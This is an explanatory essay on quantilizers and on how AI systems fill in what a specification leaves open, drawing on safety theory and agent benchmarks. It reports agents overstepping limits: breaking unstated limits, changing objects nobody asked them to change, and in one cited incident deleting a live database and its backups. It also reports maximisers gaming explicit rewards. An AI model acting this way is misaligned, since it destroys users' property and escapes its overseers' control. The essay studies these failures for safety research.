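A 5% quantilizer can make an answer at most 20 times as likely as before. The penalty used in reward training sets no such limit for individual answers. When the penalty is weak, a slightly higher reward can make a rare answer thousands of times as likely.

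### What happens to the birds

Suppose 5% of the pictures in a large collection show birds, and the score is 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else. A 5% quantilizer returns each bird picture with probability p(x)/0.05. This equals p(x|"a bird"), so the quantilizer is a faithful sampler. A 10% quantilizer returns something other than a bird half the time.

At q = 1%, the result depends on how ties are handled. Under Turner's rule, all the bird pictures stay in the pool, so the result is still a faithful sample. But *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) follows Taylor in allowing tied outputs to be ranked in any order. The quantilizer then samples from only a fifth of the bird pictures, and these could all be robins if the robins happened to be ranked first.

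The result is quite different if the base distribution is already p(x|"a bird") and the score measures typicality. The table uses the usual typicality order, from robin to penguin.

| Rule | Robin | Sparrow | Eagle | Ostrich | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 85% quantilizer | 47% | 35% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% quantilizer | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
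| Quantilizer at 40% or less | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-of-2 | 64% | 27% | 7% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Best-of-5 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% | 0.008% | 0.00003% |

A 40% quantilizer returns only robins, yet it still meets its guarantee, because robins are only 2.5 times as common as in the base distribution. The guarantee limits how far an output's probability can rise but doesn't stop it from falling to zero. Best-of-n never removes the penguin, though at n = 5 it would take more than three million requests on average to see one.

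The robin pictures still vary. If the score depends only on the species, a 40% quantilizer draws fairly from all the pictures of robins, with their different branches and weather. When all outputs are equally likely, a quantilizer removes log₂(1/q) bits of variety, which is 4.3 bits for a 5% quantilizer. That is a tiny part of the variety among photographs, but the species accounted for only 2 bits, so losing 4.3 bits can remove most of the variety a user would notice.

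In the earlier example of a picture with ten independent features, an ordinary picture had the most common value for six of them. If the score counts how many features have their most common value, a 5% quantilizer returns pictures with nine on average, and 12% of its pictures have all ten. The quantilizer's pictures are much more standard than ordinary ones, although it makes no single picture more than 20 times as likely as it was under ordinary sampling.

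Quantilization therefore restores variety only in features that don't affect the score. A designer who wants more kinds of bird has to score all species equally, and if the score measures only whether a picture shows a bird, sampling from the pictures of birds gives the same result as quantilizing.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the problem of sameness, because it adds up the harm done by each output separately. A robin is harmless on its own, and any harm comes from showing millions of people the same one, which h(x) can't represent.

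### When the guarantee applies

Carey treats the true value of an action as the sum of an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. The agent has demonstrations, usually from people, which serve as the base distribution. Carey assumes that the implicit reward averages at least −k over these demonstrations, meaning that people mostly follow even the rules they forget to write down.

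He then asks which strategy has the best guaranteed result, and the answer depends on how wrong the explicit reward can be.

- If the implicit part can be very bad but never better than some fixed amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. When the implicit part is never positive, the average true value is at least the quantilizer's average explicit reward minus k/q.
- If the implicit part can be very good but never worse than some fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the explicit reward or imitating the demonstrations.
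- If it can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

Good surprises can be a problem in the last case because the demonstrations can then include terrible actions and wonderful ones that cancel out on average. A quantilizer might drop the wonderful actions and keep the terrible ones.

A typicality score has this weakness when it ranks pictures. Some users would value the penguin far more than its score reflects, but the quantilizer removes it first. The guarantee is much more relevant to the worthless pictures that Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers scored extremely highly. Such pictures are very rare among natural photographs, so a quantilizer that used photographs as its base would hardly ever return one.

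Carey also considers methods that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. These methods still select a single action, which may be the one with the hidden harm. Adding a bonus for common outputs to a fit score has the same limitation, because the system still returns only the highest-scoring output.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward differed from the true goal. To build each quantilizer, he ranked recorded human attempts by explicit reward and trained a network to imitate the best fraction of them. He compared these networks with one that imitated all the attempts and with agents trained to maximise the explicit reward.

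| Task | Human attempts | True goal | Explicit reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Reach the finish quickly | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Stay up and move forward | Forward lean | Leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

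In all three tasks, the maximisers got high explicit rewards but poor true results, and the quantilizers beat them. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers that used larger fractions were hardly better. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

These results don't match the theory. The guarantee applied only in Pinball, where the implicit part was a penalty for trapping the ball and so could never be positive. Yet lowering q had no clear effect in Pinball, and the best result came from Hopper, where the guarantee didn't apply.

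Carey points out that his networks had only samples from the base distribution and imitated them imperfectly. The amount of data may explain part of the pattern, since the best 1% is about 38 attempts in Hopper but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Pinball. With three tasks and five training runs for each setting, the experiments are good evidence that maximising a poor reward is worse than imitating people, but weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitating them.

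### Choosing the base distribution

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. But if 5% of the apples are rotten and those apples also have the highest scores, a 5% quantilizer always returns a rotten one. It guarantees only that a rotten apple is at most 20 times as likely as under a random choice, and 20 times 5% is 100%.

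The base distribution must also produce good outputs reasonably often. If every combination of pixels were equally likely, the top 5% would be television static. An agent that imitates people has a similar problem with tasks that people rarely manage. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a 5% quantilizer would return such a plan at most 20 times in a million. To return one reliably, q would have to be about one in a million. The limit on harm would then be a million times the harm expected from the base distribution, which gives almost no protection.

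A quantilizer is safe because it stays close to what the base distribution already does, so it is least useful for the tasks where people most need something new. This seems to be the approach's main weakness. MIRI accepts that using fewer extraordinary strategies reduces the benefits as well as the risks. It also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

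The trade-off looks much better when an editor wants only a modest improvement on ordinary work. A 10% quantilizer can provide a picture that is better than nine in ten from a trustworthy generator, at no more than ten times the usual risk.

### Long plans made of likely steps

According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The limit of 1/q applies to a single decision, so an agent that quantilizes each of m steps separately can make a whole plan up to (1/q)ᵐ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

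Suppose a plan is a sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the score is the number of heads. A 50% quantilizer applied to each toss always returns heads, the better-scoring half of the outcomes. It therefore always produces 100 heads in a row, making that sequence about 10³⁰ times as likely as under fair tossing, although each individual head is only twice as likely. A 5% quantilizer applied to whole sequences returns about 60 heads on average, and makes no sequence more than 20 times as likely as under fair tossing.

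When language models write text, a common setting keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a total probability of about 90%. This is nearly a 90% quantilizer with probability as its score, so each token becomes at most about 1.11 times as likely. But over 500 tokens, those increases could multiply to a factor of more than 10²².

Quantilizing the whole plan at once restores the guarantee, but a 5% quantilizer then has only 4.3 bits of selection for the entire plan. Over 100 steps, that allows very little improvement per step. The agent also has to generate and score complete plans in advance, which is hard when later steps depend on what happens along the way.

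*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies quantilization for agents that make a series of decisions while receiving a reward signal that may be wrong. It takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent could adjust it as the agent learns about its surroundings.

### A maximiser with a short list

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is a maximiser restricted to short strategies. In a numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, on average one plan in every 1/q is in the top fraction q, so the first such plan will usually have a number not much larger than 1/q. Naming the plan by its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits, which is 4.3 bits when q is 5% and 20 bits when q is one in a million. A maximiser that can choose any plan nameable in a few more bits than that will therefore score at least about as well as the quantilizer.

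The critics conclude that quantilization is no safer than limiting the length of a maximiser's output, which they don't regard as safe. However, equivalence in score doesn't imply the same limit on harm, which is what quantilization guarantees. A maximiser restricted to a fresh random list of 20 plans for each decision is using best-of-20 and has the same limit on harm as a 5% quantilizer. If the list is fixed, the maximiser returns the same plan every time, so a bad plan at the top would do its full harm on every request.

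In a programming language, a very short program may be enough to start a powerful search for the highest score. If the base distribution consists of random programs, a 50-bit program that does this has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, and a quantilizer with a q that small could return it every time. The critics are right about this combination of base and fraction, but a 5% quantilizer based on human actions would be much harder to turn into a maximiser.

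Discussing Armstrong's argument, MIRI says that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would build a maximiser in only one of 10,000 cases, a 1% quantilizer would build one in at most one of 100. But if the base distribution consists of programmers' actions, writing an optimiser may be ordinary. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too.

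### Building one

*Quantilization*, a reference entry on an AI safety community website, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train one is an open problem.

Quantilization is easier for pictures and short texts than for actions in the world. A program can generate 1,000 pictures, score them and return one of the best 50 at random, without any new training. An agent acting in the world can't carry out 1,000 plans and keep one, so it has to predict how each plan would turn out, and any errors in those predictions become part of the score.

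## From pictures to goals: what happens to the features a specification leaves open

People also use short descriptions, such as "free up some disk space" or "increase our advertising revenue", to say what they want done. Whoever carries out the instruction has to decide many details that its author never mentioned. If plans behaved like pictures, most of those details would take their usual values, as the branch and the pose do when a generator draws a robin.

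In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known warning on this subject in AI safety, and it predicts almost the opposite. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

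### The general argument

Both predictions start from the same three premises:

1. A specification settles some features of the result and leaves others open.
2. The system's score still varies with the open features.
3. The system returns the result with the highest score.

It follows that the open features take whatever values raise the score most, whether or not the author would have chosen them.

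An agent may treat a requirement as open even when the specification states it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that considers a design meeting a stated requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason the agent finds acceptable.

In context, a specification can also settle more than it states. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The user doesn't have to add that active projects and files without a backup should stay. The agent can check the backups to find out which files lack one.

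The premise about the score fails when every value of a feature scores the same. This is probably common for features unrelated to the task, such as the name of a temporary file. As with birds that tie for best match, the specification's author still doesn't decide the outcome.

Language models usually sample instead of maximising, so repeated requests might reveal the different readings of a vague instruction. Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, using three models that write code and versions of 378 short Python tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They drew ten programs for each task at a temperature of 0.8, and counted two programs as the same reading if they gave the same results on every test input.

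All ten programs agreed on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of gap. With 25 programs, the range was 24% to 62%. On average, the programs disagreed more than programs written from the original descriptions did. But the argument only requires the system to strongly favour one way of filling the gap, not a strict maximum.

### Why open features might go to extremes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a result of the kind Russell described. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot has an objective, called the proxy, that mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. They assume that:

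- the person always prefers more of every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the proxy rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the rest;
- the robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy doesn't mention ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does mention. That would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

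This may not be bad, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the result is arbitrarily bad. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Every incomplete proxy then eventually does more harm than good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and quality are at 1 and the other two at 7, so utility is 16. The proxy counts only revenue and quality, and the service raises both equally. Utility first rises to 20, when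 all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and quality are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises the whole way, from 2 to 14.1, so anyone who watched only the proxy would miss the fall in utility.

### A case that gives both results

In this model, the proxy does not depend on the unmentioned attributes at all. The scores that produce prototypes do, and they are higher when the features the description leaves open have ordinary values. A small example can cover both cases.

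Suppose a system divides 10 units between x, which the specification mentions, and y, which it doesn't. Neither can be below zero. The usual value of y is 5, and the score includes a penalty for moving away from it:

score = x − λ(y − 5)², with x + y = 10

Here λ is the weight on ordinariness. Replacing x with 10 − y gives a slope of −1 − 2λ(y − 5), which is zero at:

y = 5 − 1/(2λ)

If this is negative, the best available y is 0. The last column of the table assumes that the author really wants to maximise x times y.

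| Weight on ordinariness (λ) | y | x | Value to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.95 | 5.05 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 24.8 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.15 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 13.9 |
| 0.1 or less | 0 | 10 | 0 |

At λ = 1, y stays close to its usual value and the author loses almost nothing, but at λ = 0.1 the system uses up all of y.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes the case where λ is zero, but the table shows that a small positive weight doesn't help. They also prove that, with a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is a real gain if the robot keeps the unmentioned attributes at their starting values. The example approaches this case as λ grows without limit, provided y starts at 5.

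The two forecasts are therefore compatible. Open features stay near their usual values when the score's reward for ordinariness is large compared with what the system could gain by changing them. Caricatures in images are an intermediate case, with one feature exaggerated and the rest still recognisable.

A default that holds for a weak system can fail for a more capable one, because the more capable system can gain more by departing from it. Suppose the system finds a better method, so that each unit of y it gives up yields k units of x. The best y is then 5 − k/(2λ). At λ = 1, a system with k = 1 leaves y at 4.5, but a system with k = 10 reduces it to 0 under the same specification.

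The weight can also differ between features. If y normally varies around 5 with a standard deviation of s, adding its log-probability to the score is the same as setting λ to 1/(2s²), and the best y is 5 − s². A feature that varies little therefore stays close to its usual value, while one with a standard deviation above about 2.2 goes to zero, even though people may care about it just as much.

### Two objections to the warning

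*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that maximising a quantity is likely to push other variables to unusual values, but that this is less obvious if the system only has to reach plausible values. In its example, a system that only had to bring x to 5 could leave y at 5 too. But if it also had to be as sure as possible that x stayed at 5, it might still use up y as a reserve.

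A system can push variables to extremes without knowing its environment perfectly, contrary to an objection in *AGI is likely to be cautious*. Suppose each unit of y that the system gives up yields either no x or 2 units of x, with equal probability. The average is still 1, so a system that maximises its average score makes the same choice as before. Uncertainty does help prevent extremes when an extreme value of y might also damage x, as when a factory that stops maintaining its machines risks losing production, but then the system protects y only as far as x depends on it.

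### How agents fill in what instructions omit

Studies of current systems mostly find that they fill in what a request leaves open with usual values, at least for matters of style and design. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to write Python programs using at least one external library (a package of ready-made code), but didn't say which. The reference solutions for 305 tasks didn't use NumPy, a very popular library for numerical work, but the models used it in 192 of those tasks.

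Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for projects that need high performance, such as a fast trading platform, without specifying a language. The models chose Python in 58% of cases, though it is relatively slow, and never chose Rust, which is much faster. When asked to rank the best languages for each project, the models gave rankings that poorly predicted which languages they used. They defaulted to a familiar language even though it wasn't the one they would recommend. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may choose better.

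Defaults often suit the prompt's author. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and wrote prompts that each included half of the requirements for one task. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The prototype account predicts roughly this difference, since a model can default to a usual format but must depart from its usual response when circumstances are unusual.

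The defaults also changed under the same prompts. A 2024 update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, so developers who rely on a default are relying on a particular version of the model. Stating every requirement has a drawback too, because the models followed stated requirements less accurately as the list grew longer.

The results are more worrying when the instruction omits a limit on what the agent may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 computer tasks, using complete instructions and versions that left something out. It ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its actions.

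| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents mostly did no harm but didn't finish when they had no goal. When the limits were left out instead, they finished as often as before but almost always broke those limits.

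This result seems to fit the theorem, but the design of the test explains part of it. Huang and colleagues supplied tools that crossed the limits and removed the text that forbade using them. An agent that uses a tool nobody has forbidden isn't necessarily pushing anything to an extreme. Still, without the rule, the agents' own defaults hardly ever kept them within the limits.

The agents also seldom asked for information or permission. They did so in about one in ten of the incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses, and in about one in four with the fourth. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering those requests would have raised compliance with the missing limits only from 4.7% to 9.4%.

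In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. The instructions varied in how clearly they identified the thing to change. When the instructions named it exactly, the agent did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest references, this fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of the runs the agent changed something it shouldn't have.

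In the logs, the agents found a plausible object nearby and acted on it without checking which one the user meant. This behaviour is closer to the prototype than to Russell's extremes, but it still did damage. The agents acted almost as often when the instruction implied that a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it implied that the mistake would stay contained (65.5%). So they didn't become more cautious as the stakes rose, which is when a larger λ would be most useful. Two of the three models were small, and the researchers had switched off the step where users approve each action, so these rates may not apply to everyday use.

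In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's tests, the best of 16 models met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. The tests included only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so the result doesn't measure how often agents fail in general. A direct test of Russell's warning would need to vary how hard an agent optimises, and none of these studies did.

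### Is the pull towards the ordinary good for safety?

One argument for favouring ordinary plans is that it protects people. Most ordinary plans are harmless, partly because people stop using plans that regularly go wrong. The quantilizer's limit on harm depends on the same idea. On this view, designers should give ordinariness a large weight, especially in systems that could gain a lot by departing from it.

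A default also hides a decision the user never made. One of Richter and Papadakis's tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Both readings fit the wording, but because the model used the same one every time, the user had no sign that there was a choice.

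In 23% to 55% of the altered tasks, all ten programs implemented the same reading and failed the original tests, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions. Some of these failures were probably sensible guesses, since the tests accept only what the original author meant.

This is a particular problem for software that asks a clarifying question only when a model's answers disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini, such questions raised the success rate on ambiguous tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the original descriptions. But for 23% of the ambiguous tasks, all the programs implemented the same wrong reading from the start, so the software asked no question.

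Both answers can be right, because they concern different harms. The same default may prevent an accident and still give the user something they didn't want. A system could keep its defaults and list the main ones for the user to correct, which would preserve most of the protection. However, it can list only the choices it detects, and a model that always settles on one reading may not detect the alternatives.

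### Where plans differ from pictures

The features of a picture rarely compete with each other. Leaves behind a robin don't make it look less like a robin, so a generator gains little by removing them. But plans use money, time and storage, and anything the instruction doesn't mention may be using some of them. If a user asks an agent to free up storage, every document the agent keeps takes up space it could have freed. Extreme values are therefore a more serious risk for plans than for pictures.

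A user can also look at a picture and discard it, but some of an agent's actions are hard to undo. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a delivered email and a paid deposit. The researchers therefore graded the final state of every simulated business and mailbox, as well as what the agent wrote.

What counts as usual also depends more on the situation. The same study notes that a user's home address belongs in a delivery form but not in a group email about a friend's birthday dinner. An agent that learned only how often people share their address would get one of these cases wrong.

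Most importantly, an ordinary action can be harmful. A standard picture of a robin does no damage wherever it appears, but deleting a database can be routine or disastrous, depending on the database. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that provided a system car-rental businesses relied on. An agent reportedly working on a task in a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups.

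In the paper's own tests, agents did more than the job required in 14% to 38% of runs when the job was to change a single object, such as a file or a branch. The figure rose to 60% for shared controls that direct traffic and 77% for those that manage infrastructure, though the 77% comes from few tasks. A change to a shared control can look normal and still affect everything connected to it. A score for how ordinary a plan is would therefore have to account for the plan's effects in the particular situation, which are much harder to judge than whether a bird looks like a robin.
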